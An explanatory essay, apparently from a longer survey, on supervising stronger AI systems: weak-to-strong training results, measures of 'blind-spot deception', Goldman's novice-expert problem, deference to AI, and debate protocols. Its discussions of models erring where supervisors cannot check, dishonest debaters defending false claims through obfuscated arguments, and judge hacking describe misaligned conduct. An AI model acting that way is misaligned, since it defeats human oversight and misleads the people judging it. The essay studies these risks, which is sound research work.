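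The researchers then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. The two accounts differ on which method this was. The announcement calls it the most effective one, while the technical account calls it one of the best and says it had reached only 0.78. If the technical account is right, Anthropic reported no production trial of its best method. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't get a clear enough signal of Sonnet's own preferences, but also say that the agents' methods tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data used to develop them.

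Anthropic describes the problem it chose as "unusually well-suited to automation" because there was a single objective score to improve, the PGR. Calculating the PGR requires correct answers. Anthropic hopes that a method found this way would also work on tasks without correct answers, and could then be used to train models to evaluate research that is hard to score. That is possible, but the results for code show that methods can transfer badly even between two tasks that both have correct answers.

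### Whether human supervisors resemble small models

All of these experiments use a small model's mistakes as a substitute for people's. Burns and colleagues doubted that the substitution was fair, and their own results make that doubt more pressing. The students did well partly because a small model's errors were hard for them to imitate. They had not been pretrained to predict what small models say, but pretraining on human writing consists largely of learning to predict what people say, so a person's mistakes may be among the easiest for a language model to learn.

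Human errors are also often systematic. The raters in Shapira and colleagues' work tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user. Raters who can't follow a medical argument may judge it by how confident it sounds. A student could learn either habit as easily as it could learn to ignore sarcasm, and more labels from the same people would reinforce it. Researchers who work on eliciting latent knowledge call the resulting model a human simulator, meaning one that gives the answer a person would reach instead of the best answer it could give.

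In initial experiments with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that students gained less when their supervisor's errors were easier to imitate. The confidence term could still help, but it might not help with human errors. It reinforces whatever the student already tends to predict, and a model pretrained on human text might tend to predict what a person would say.

The experiments may also overstate how well the method works, because the students' pretraining data probably included examples of people doing the tasks well. The internet has many simple science questions like those in one of the datasets, with answers from people who know more science than a small language model does. There would be no such examples of something no human can do, so a model's ability to do it might be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues have some evidence against this worry. They used AlexNet,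 an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer vision models that had learned from images without any labels, and the students became significantly more accurate than AlexNet.

They proposed checking the analogy by having schoolchildren of about eight or nine supervise the strongest models, while adults have the correct answers. This would be a better test than using another pair of models, because the labels would contain real human mistakes. Some doubt would remain, because a child's arithmetic mistakes may not resemble an expert's mistakes about a proof that no expert understands.

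### Errors where the supervisor cannot see them

The PGR is also an average, so it doesn't show where the student's remaining errors are. Suppose two students both score 72%. One makes mistakes on questions of every difficulty, and a supervisor who looks through its answers will notice the mistakes on easy questions. The other makes mistakes only on questions where the supervisor would be guessing, so she will find nothing wrong with its work and may decide to trust it, although its PGR is the same.

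Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, looked for errors of this second kind in models that are now old, such as GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. A weak model taught a stronger one to prefer harmless answers. They then repeated the training with a conflicting goal, either by directly rewarding some harmful choices or by also training the student to be helpful. They collected the cases that the student got right without the conflict and wrong with it. Their "deception score" was the share of these cases in which the weak model was unsure of the answer but a copy of the strong model trained on correct labels was confident and right.

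In the reward-modelling experiments, the scores were mostly around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the gap between the models widened. Part of this rise is automatic, because a more capable student is confident about more of the questions its supervisor is unsure about. Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than the number of such questions, and concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

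A less dramatic explanation is that where the supervisor is unsure, its labels are often wrong or close to even, so they give the student little reason to resist the conflicting goal. The student will tend to follow that goal there first, whether or not it has any idea of what the supervisor knows. In the version with direct rewards, training pushed the student towards harmful answers only when it already leaned towards them, which would happen most often where the labels were poor. A more capable student might just be better at satisfying both goals, by following the conflicting one only where the labels matter least. Yang and colleagues concede that they couldn't separate deception from the effect of wrong labels in students trained without a conflicting goal.

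Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, used a simpler measure that needs no ceiling model. They counted an error as "blind-spot deception" if the strong model scored the correct answer below 0.25 while the weak model scored it between 0.25 and 0.75. They used two datasets of human preferences about harmless answers, and trained each model either by supervised fine-tuning (imitating preferred answers) or by reinforcement learning.

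| Weak model's training, then strong model's | PKU-SafeRLHF dataset | HH-RLHF dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then fine-tuning | 0.2% of errors | 2.3% of errors |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

The range is very wide, which is a good reason not to rely on an average score. Training the strong model with reinforcement learning gave the higher figure in every pairing, but the worst combination differed between the datasets. Osooli and colleagues found that the figure was closely related to how much the strong model's scores varied, and they suggest using that variation as an early warning. They call the evidence exploratory because it comes from eight settings and one family of models.

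The relationship may also follow partly from the definition. If nearly all of a model's scores lie close to 0.5, few can fall below 0.25, so few errors can count as confident. As the scores spread out, more errors will count. The measure also doesn't adjust for how often the weak model is unsure. If the weak model were unsure about everything, every confident mistake by the strong model would count as deception.

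"Deception" is therefore too strong a word for what either group measured. To deceive someone ordinarily means to say something false because it will mislead them. Both groups measured which questions a model got wrong and how confident it or another model was. An honest doctor who is confidently wrong about a disease her patient has never heard of would satisfy Osooli and colleagues' definition. "Blind-spot error" would describe the results without implying a motive.

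An experiment could come closer to testing for deception by changing what the supervisor can recognise while keeping its labels the same. For example, researchers could give two groups of student models identical labels and tell only one group that the supervisor can't read French. If that group then made more harmful choices in French, the information about the supervisor would be affecting its behaviour, and poor labels would be a less likely explanation.

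Blind-spot errors are still worth reducing, because a supervisor can miss them even when nothing is deceiving her. Yang and colleagues tried training students only on correct labels that the weak model was confident about. This didn't help, perhaps because it left the student with no examples from the areas where the weak model was unsure. Putting a model of intermediate ability between the supervisor and the student helped somewhat, presumably because it could answer some questions that the weak model couldn't.

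## How a novice can choose between experts

A supervisor who knows she has blind spots can ask someone more knowledgeable for advice, but then she has to decide whose advice to take. In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates doubts that a novice can do this. Critias has defined temperance as knowledge of knowledge itself, which would let people recognise who knows what. Socrates asks how someone with only this knowledge could tell a doctor from a man pretending to be one. That person would have to find out whether the man's statements about health and disease are true and his treatments right, which only another doctor could do. Socrates concludes that people can recognise experts only in their own craft.

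A patient doesn't need to know medicine to notice that her fever has gone. One recovery proves little, since many fevers also go away under a quack's care. But if one healer's patients keep recovering while another's keep dying, she has a good reason to prefer the first, unless he takes only easy cases.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how far a novice can get in deciding which of two supposed experts to believe when they contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to judge them by, and she lacks the time or ability to become an expert herself. Goldman was replying to John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's reliance on experts "blind" because she lacks their reasons. Goldman agreed that she usually does, but thought she could still have grounds for believing that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. If a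 stranger tells you a theorem you can't assess, you have more reason to believe it if the stranger is a mathematics professor than if the stranger is a nine-year-old.

Goldman called a claim esoteric if the novice can't check it from her own knowledge, and exoteric if she can. That a scan shows an early tumour is esoteric for most patients, but the date on the scan is exoteric. He considered five kinds of evidence that might help her choose between experts whose main claims are esoteric:

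1. the arguments the rivals give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by third parties, including credentials
4. the rivals' interests and biases
5. their track records

### Judging an argument one can't follow

A novice who accepts a conclusion because of the argument for it has to judge whether the premises are true and how well they support the conclusion. In a specialised field she can usually do neither. Goldman suggested that she could instead watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, she may infer that the first probably knows the subject better, even though she can't tell whether the answers are good. Goldman gave much less weight to speed and fluency, because coached witnesses can also answer quickly and fluently.

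Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks this evidence fails where people most need it. In public arguments about climate change, industry's advocates have a rebuttal ready for everything, and a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who isn't good at debating. Levy seems right, since someone who can count rebuttals but not assess them will catch only the quacks who have none. Researchers who propose debate between AI systems hope that formal rules will make bad rebuttals easier to expose.

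### When numbers count

If nearly all the other experts agree with one of the rivals, the novice seems to have an excellent reason to believe that rival. Goldman used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to work out when this is true. Suppose that experts X and Y both believe a claim H. Learning this multiplies the odds that H is true by

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

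The left-hand fraction is the value of X's opinion alone, and the right-hand fraction is what Y's agreement adds. Say X would believe H 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. If the novice starts with even odds, X's belief in H raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If Y is equally reliable and reached the same view separately, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

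Now suppose Y believes whatever X believes. Y would agree with X whether H was true or false, so the right-hand fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers adopt all his opinions. A thousand of them would leave the odds at 4 to 1. Even if Y follows X in only 40% of cases, Y's agreement is no evidence as long as Y follows X just as often when X is wrong as when X is right.

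Agreement between experts can be evidence even when one has studied the other's reasoning. Expert Y might study expert X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and end up agreeing. If Y would do so 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that X is right by 1.5.

A small group can therefore outweigh a larger one. If three independent experts as reliable as X support H, and a fourth, equally reliable, opposes it along with nine followers, the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of H, even though its supporters are outnumbered ten to three. Goldman wrote that he wouldn't advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

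The novice has to know how the experts came to agree, which is much harder than counting them. Goldman noted that two experts who have never influenced each other may have learned the same mistake from a third. Levy adds that scientists have to depend on one another, because they can't repeat all the work they rely on. The appropriate amount of deference differs between fields, and he thinks only people who know a field well can recognise when there is too much. Climate sceptics exploit this by admitting there is a consensus and calling it groupthink.

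### Credentials and conflicts of interest

A novice who asks third parties to rate the experts has to know which third parties to trust, so she may be no better off. Credentials are at least easy to look up. Goldman treated them as another form of agreement, because a university awards a degree to people who have mastered the methods and accepted the basic facts that it considers important. A degree helps the novice only if the university is right about those methods and facts. Both sides of a long-running dispute usually have people with impressive credentials. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who supported campaigns that cast doubt on mainstream science.

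She may also be able to find out who is paying the experts. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference is a reason to be more cautious about a company's favourable report, though it doesn't show how many reports were biased, since companies may fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well.

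This evidence is less useful when both rivals have something to gain, and it can fail completely when a whole field shares a bias, for example if researchers routinely exaggerate their findings to attract funding for their subject. The tobacco industry paid for research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Levy points out that climate scientists also depend on grants, and he thinks it takes expertise to see why the tobacco money was corrupting in a way that government grants are not.

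### Predictions that anyone can check later

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, but a novice who can't judge claims in the field also can't tell which of an expert's past claims were right. His solution was to point out that a claim can be esoteric (one a novice can't check) at one time and exoteric (one she can check) at another. When he was writing, few people could say whether an eclipse of the sun would be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On the day itself, anyone there will be able to find out by looking up. Someone who repeatedly makes correct predictions like this must have some special knowledge, and a novice can establish that without learning any astronomy.

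Novices can judge repairs in the same way. Most people can't say what will fix a broken air conditioner, but they can feel whether it works afterwards. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks a treatment from tens of thousands of medicines and the patient keeps getting better. This largely answers Plato. Goldman added that once novices have identified a few experts by their records, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend. But he admitted that novices often can't get the records. Jurors, for instance, can't investigate expert witnesses themselves.

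Even an expert with a good record may have earned it on a different question from the one the novice needs answered. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new ones work, he is good at replacing brake pads, but you still don't know whether the old ones needed replacing. In policy disputes, experts may not agree on what happened. One study estimated that the 2008 recession led to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in wealthy countries, but there is also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. A novice can't score forecasts of the recession's effects on health until somebody settles what those effects were. *Expert authority and its assessment*, a 2025 paper in *Social Epistemology*, makes the related point that an expert has authority on a particular question only if her belief about that question is well founded.

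Using track records can also make them less useful. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. They each tossed the coin once a round and revised their beliefs, some more accurately than others. They could all see how well the others had predicted past tosses. In one version, the scientists ranked one another by these records but relied only on their own tosses. In the other, they also mixed the top-ranked scientists' opinions into their own, to varying degrees. Mixing in these opinions made their beliefs less accurate overall, and made a scientist's standing in the community a worse guide to her accuracy.

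Huang attributes this to the group settling too early on the opinions of a few people. The simulation is too simple to show how often this happens in real science, but it shows that people who defer to those with the best records can lose the independence that would have made their agreement informative.

### Whether it takes an expert to use the evidence

Levy concludes that novices can't settle a dispute between experts by using Goldman's criteria, because using any of them well enough would take expertise in the field. He compares novices who try to "epistemic trespassers", experts who pass judgement on questions outside their own field. For example, an expert on how viruses evolve usually isn't qualified to decide whether a lockdown does more good than harm. If trespassers are unreliable despite their training, novices are unlikely to do better. Watson (2025) also argues in *Expert Authority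 and Objectivity* that the public isn't equipped to decide between experts who disagree.

Levy thinks people use the criteria to extend trust they already have, though he doesn't deny that they can gain knowledge this way. Someone who trusts mainstream universities will trust the people those universities employ, and the same reasoning will lead someone who trusts an unreliable institution to trust its experts. Reminding the second person to check credentials won't help. Levy would rather change people's surroundings, for instance by giving reliable news sources a wider reach.

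This is a strong objection to using arguments, numbers, credentials, or interests to settle a dispute from scratch. It is weaker against track records. Levy's main examples are disputes that have lasted for years, which easily checked evidence failed to settle. He says that where a track record is easy to read, people have usually used it already and the dispute doesn't persist. In those cases the criterion works, and we tend not to notice because the dispute is over. Nobody seriously argues about whether astronomers or astrologers are better at predicting eclipses. A novice can check an eclipse prediction with her own eyes, without already trusting astronomers. When an adviser is new, as AI systems often are, people haven't had time to use the record yet.

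Goldman's account therefore holds up best for claims that novices can eventually check. The other kinds of evidence can extend trust from those claims to related ones, which is roughly what Levy allows. Such evidence is little help to officials choosing between two thirty-year energy plans if the officials have no reliable adviser to start from.

### Deferring to AI systems

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the idea of epistemic authority to AI systems that reliably outperform their users in some field. The main argument for deferring to them completely rests on their track records. If a system is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion risks making you wrong more often. Suppose it answers 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and you overrule it on ten. Even if those ten include all five of its mistakes, you also spoil five correct answers, so you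 do no better than the system would have done alone.

Lange still rejects complete deference, partly because a system's success can make people forget that it is fallible. He would have users defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question is outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
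- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

These conditions are sensible, but a novice may struggle to apply them. A novice who has to decide whether a dissenting system is comparably reliable faces Goldman's problem again. The last condition is the easiest to apply, because a patient may know that she stopped taking her medicine even if the system lacks that information.

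Some philosophers doubt that AI systems should be compared with human experts. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however accurate they are. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque systems challenge the accepted account of how scientists trust one another. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys how people judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new challenge. A novice deciding which answer to believe can mostly ignore whether "expert" is the right word, but she shouldn't assume that the evidence she uses to judge people will work equally well for machines.

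Many language models generate a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps written out before the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) warns that this text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and that users often see only a summary of it. The paper cites evidence that an explanation can increase people's trust even when its content is random, and that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source. It recommends against asking models to explain their answers at all. That seems too strict, because some explanations contain claims that a novice can check, such as a quotation from a document she has. But if developers have trained a model to persuade, its fluency and ready answers are very weak evidence that it is right, because training would have encouraged them whether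 or not it was right.

Agreement is much weaker evidence when the experts are copies of one model. Suppose one expert's answer moves the odds that a claim is true from even to 4 to 1. If ten independent experts with the same reliability agreed, the odds would be about a million to one. Ten copies of an equally reliable model might leave them close to 4 to 1. Asking several copies can expose an occasional slip, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Models from different developers may be more independent, but researchers have to measure how often they make the same errors.

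Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than people, because they don't face social or economic pressures. But their developers do, and a model trained on human approval may favour answers that please its users even if nobody paid for those answers, so a novice can't find this bias by looking up who funded them.

If two copies of one model argue for opposite answers, most of the kinds of evidence Goldman describes can't help a novice choose between them, because the copies have the same track record, test results and developer. Outside experts might still favour one of the answers, but if the question is beyond every human expert, the novice has only the copies' arguments to go on.

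## Debate: how a limited judge could rule on a stronger system's claims

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two equally capable systems, which can be copies of one model, argue before a weaker judge who may not be able to tell alone which one is right. The judge picks the system that said the most useful true things, and only the winner earns a reward. Each system chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a lie.

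Suppose a judge asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. The judge likes the sound of Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Good debaters go straight to the point on which the choice depends, so the judge never hears a full comparison of the two places. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she would have lost, because she would have conceded that Bali was better than Alaska.

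The debates are mainly for training, and afterwards developers can ask a system for its answer without running one. Irving and colleagues rest the proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system trying to win should learn to tell the truth, because an equally capable opponent would expose false claims. The researchers thought the claim might hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it fails, debate would train systems to lie persuasively.

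Goldman's novice could only watch how well two experts answered each other. In a debate, the rules can also make the debaters narrow their disagreement until the judge can settle it.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 1,024. A program could test each number in turn, taking 1,024 steps. The right answer is 172, but Alice says 173 because she counts 391 as a prime when it is 17 × 23. The judge has time to test only one number.

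Alice must first say how many primes lie in each half of the range. The judge checks that her two figures add up to 173. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the figures must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way.

| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 1 to 512 | 98 | 97 |
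| 2 | 257 to 512 | 44 | 43 |
| 3 | 385 to 512 | 22 | 21 |
| 5 | 385 to 416 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 389 to 392 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 391 | 1 | 0 |

After ten rounds, only one number is left. The judge tests 391, finds that 17 divides it, and rules for Bob. Alice would have lost wherever she put the extra prime, because Bob would have challenged whichever count included it. If she had told the truth, Bob could only have challenged correct counts, and the final test would have confirmed hers.

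This is a small version of an example from Irving and colleagues. A range of a million numbers would take 20 rounds, and a billion would take 30. The method also works for other computations with a fixed series of steps, such as a physics simulation with no randomness. Alice gives the state of the simulation at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the mistake.

The club player could use a debate to judge the engine's pawn push. The engine can't show her an answer to every possible reply, but a second copy of the engine can choose the reply it thinks strongest, the first copy can answer, and the two can play on until the game ends. She only needs to see who won. One game between imperfect players doesn't prove the push was good, but it is much better evidence than her own opinion.

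### What the theorem proves

A judge who only checks a single answer can handle problems in NP, whose solutions have short proofs that can be checked quickly. Irving and colleagues showed that letting a second debater object extends this range of problems, and that letting the first debater reply extends it further. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length and both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time will reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, however long it takes. One example is working out who would win from a given position in a very large game of Go with a limit on turns.

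The idea of verifying a stronger party's claims by questioning it comes from interactive proofs. Suppose a friend tells a colour-blind woman that two otherwise identical balls are different colours. She shows him the balls, puts them behind her back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so 20 right answers are strong evidence that he sees a difference she can't.

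In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a questioner of this kind can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE with a single all-powerful prover. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that Bob is still needed because Shamir's method requires a precise mathematical definition of the problem. Whether a contract clause is fair, for example, depends on human judgement, which nobody has a formula for. Shamir's theorem fails for problems that involve consulting such a judgement as a black box. A judge can still verify answers to many of them if two provers compete, because an opponent can point to the place where the argument goes wrong.

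The theorem about debate has demanding assumptions of its own:

- The judge follows the rules without error and gets the final check right.
- Both debaters can work out anything they need, however much computing it takes.
- They play perfectly and never cooperate against the judge.
- The question has a definite answer, and the judge can look up the facts on which it depends.

People and neural networks don't meet these conditions, and Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy. On the last condition, they noted that debating whether a coin landed heads is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin. They also worried that a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using two copies of one model mostly solves this, but speaking first may still be an advantage or a disadvantage. They suggested having both debaters speak at once, or holding a second debate with the order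 reversed.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Bob won the argument about primes because he knew the true count in every range. Now suppose Alice claims that a certain 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob knows she is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into two ranges and says neither range contains one. Bob would have to find a factor to say which half of her claim is false, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for a well-chosen number of this size.

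So Bob has to guess. If Alice divides the ranges so that each is equally likely to contain the factor, he has only one chance in 1,024 of guessing right ten times in a row. The debate will almost certainly end with the judge checking a number that isn't a factor and ruling for Alice, who doesn't know where the flaw is either.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) takes this example from Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020 while working on debate with Paul Christiano. The paper notes that the problem emerged naturally in practical trials, so it isn't limited to examples with specially chosen numbers.

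In this case, Bob could show the judge the fast test instead. Most false claims have no such test, but Alice can defend nearly any of them in a similar way. To defend a false claim F, she picks a claim A that neither debater can settle, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false. It's the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She can then split each assertion again by the same method. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 assertions of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which.

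Bob can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long argument, including a correct one. In both cases, nearly every step the judge looks at will be fine. Lying is therefore easier than refuting a lie in arguments like these, and the judge will either reject many true conclusions or accept many false ones, depending on whether they believe Bob.

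### Making the prover write everything down

One solution is to require Alice to write out her whole argument, down to steps a human could check. She can't do this for the 617-digit number, because she would need a line for every possible factor. If an argument is short enough for her to write out, Bob can find the mistake in it with about as much work as she put in.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this doubly-efficient debate. They proved that if the reasoning takes *T* steps and involves human judgement, the honest debater needs computing roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the reasoning. For example, developers could train a model to draft contracts by asking a human rater about a few sentences from each contract, because the debaters would have found the sentences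 that matter. The result extends to raters who sometimes give different answers to the same question, and the researchers checked the main theorem for that case in Lean.

This kind of debate saves the judge a lot of time but saves the debaters little, because they have to write everything down. A model that wrote a large program would have to explain how and why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. If a model reached the right answer but couldn't turn its reasoning into steps a person would accept, it would have nothing to submit.

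### Betting on where the flaw is

The 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, lets Bob win without finding the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with that subclaim, and in the last round a human judgement shows how far off Bob's probability was. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses points if she is wrong.

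Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it's false, so on average she gains nothing. Being unable to find the flaw herself didn't hurt Alice in the earlier kind of debate, but here it means she has no bet that she can expect to gain from.

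But a dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true and he gives each a 90% chance, she gains only 0.1 for correcting him, although he is completely wrong about the main claim. The protocol compensates by giving later rounds more weight, but this works only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if its conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong.

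A proof that needs all ten of its steps has a *ρ* of 10, and one that needs a thousand has a *ρ* of 1,000. But if two-thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has a *ρ* of about 4, however many studies there are. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence better than those that depend on every step being correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use Lean for mathematical subclaims and this protocol for the rest.

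They prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can find a stable argument and knows the answers to its subclaims. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that will win on average, whether or not the argument is stable. A true claim that has only unstable arguments will also lose, so the protocol is less useful in such cases, but it doesn't accept false claims. Developers could also tell from the prover's average score whether training had worked.

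These guarantees have several limits:

- They hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.
- The computing bound for the estimator grows about eightfold with each subclaim added to a round.
- Debates with more rounds give a weaker training signal. With a *ρ* of 4 and five rounds, developers might need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful one. This is still far fewer than the 100,000 or so they would need if Bob guessed among ten subclaims each time.
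- The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure it uses to construct one consults the correct answers, so nobody could run it on a hard question.

The last limit seems the most serious in practice, because developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator nearly as good. The theory is also still being revised. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the mistake in a version dated July 2026.

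### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how few bits of a debate the judge needs to read. They call this minimum the problem's debate query complexity. They treat a computation as a circuit of simple gates, each combining two bits into one. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, names one gate whose output he says doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its output and its two inputs, and checks whether Bob is right.

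For a circuit of 1,024 gates, the judge reads 13 bits, ten to identify one gate and three to check it. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, so doubling the number of gates raises this limit by only one bit. For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read about 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they say that around 20 are enough for an input of that length, however complex the problem, because their own formula gives 43 for a computation with a trillion gates. Even 43 bits is very little to read. A larger doubt is that the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Without it, Bob might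 be unable to find the faulty gate, just as he couldn't find the factor.

A bit is also a poor measure of human effort. A lawyer might need a week to decide whether a contract is fair, even though the answer is a single yes or no. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves questions of human value as an open problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) comes closer to measuring human effort by treating human judgement as a black box that a protocol should consult as few times as possible.

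### When the judge is wrong

These theorems don't cover a judge who consistently gets certain steps wrong. Where they involve human judgement, that judgement is correct by definition. So at best, a debate shows what follows from the answers people would give, and those answers could all contain the same mistake.

A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide here, because the debaters choose what the judge looks at. Suppose the judge misclassifies 1% of the numbers from 1 to 1,024, or about ten of them. If someone picked the final number at random, the judge would be right 99% of the time. But if Alice knows that the judge takes 391 for a prime, she can put her extra prime there, and Bob's correct challenges will lead the judge to it. Bob can still save this debate by pointing out that 17 × 23 is 391. He couldn't if the judge's mistake were about something with no simpler test, such as whether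 a clause is fair.

Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so a debater might win by opening with a popular falsehood. They suggested a majority vote among several judges as one remedy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent theoretical paper by Voudouris and colleagues, which found that judges' systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. Researchers call the exploitation of such errors judge hacking, a form of reward hacking. Judges can also have weaknesses other than gaps in knowledge, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage.

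Suppose five judges are each independently wrong about 1% of numbers. At least three of them will be wrong about a given number roughly once in 100,000, so Alice will probably find no number up to 1,024 that fools the majority. But among the first million numbers she will find about ten, so longer computations need larger juries. Extra judges add nothing if they all make the same mistakes, as with the followers of Goldman's guru, and people who learned from the same textbooks are likely to share quite a few mistakes.

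### One person questioning one model

Most people who use a language model have no opposing debater to help them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask what a person can verify by questioning a single model when both can make mistakes. The person keeps choosing details to check. She rejects the model's claim if one check fails and accepts it once enough have passed.

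Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, but the schedule breaks one of them. An organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 1% chance of finding the problem. She would need 299 independent random checks to reduce her chance of missing it to 5%, so it would be quicker to check all 100 requirements. In a debate, the opposing debater would name the broken requirement, and she would only have to check that one.

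Random checks are more effective when a false claim would fail many of them. If a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers), the judge can use Freivalds' check. She combines the columns of the result at random and compares the outcome with the same combination computed from the original matrices. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices, and it exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. If she makes no mistakes, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five checks, however the model tries to fool her.

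More checks protect the judge against false claims but make her reject more true ones. If she does each check correctly 98% of the time and a single mistake makes her reject a correct answer, she will accept a correct answer about 90% of the time after five checks, but only 67% after 20. Zhang and colleagues also show that several small checks can be more reliable than one large check that takes the same effort. In their matrix example, five random checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while multiplying the matrices by hand doesn't. However, they assumed rather than measured how demanding people would find each task.

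For this to work, the judge has to know the minimum chance that a check will expose a false claim. In these examples, the structure of the task determines that minimum. Nobody knows what it would be for the claim that one thirty-year energy plan is better than another.

### Questions that don't break down into steps

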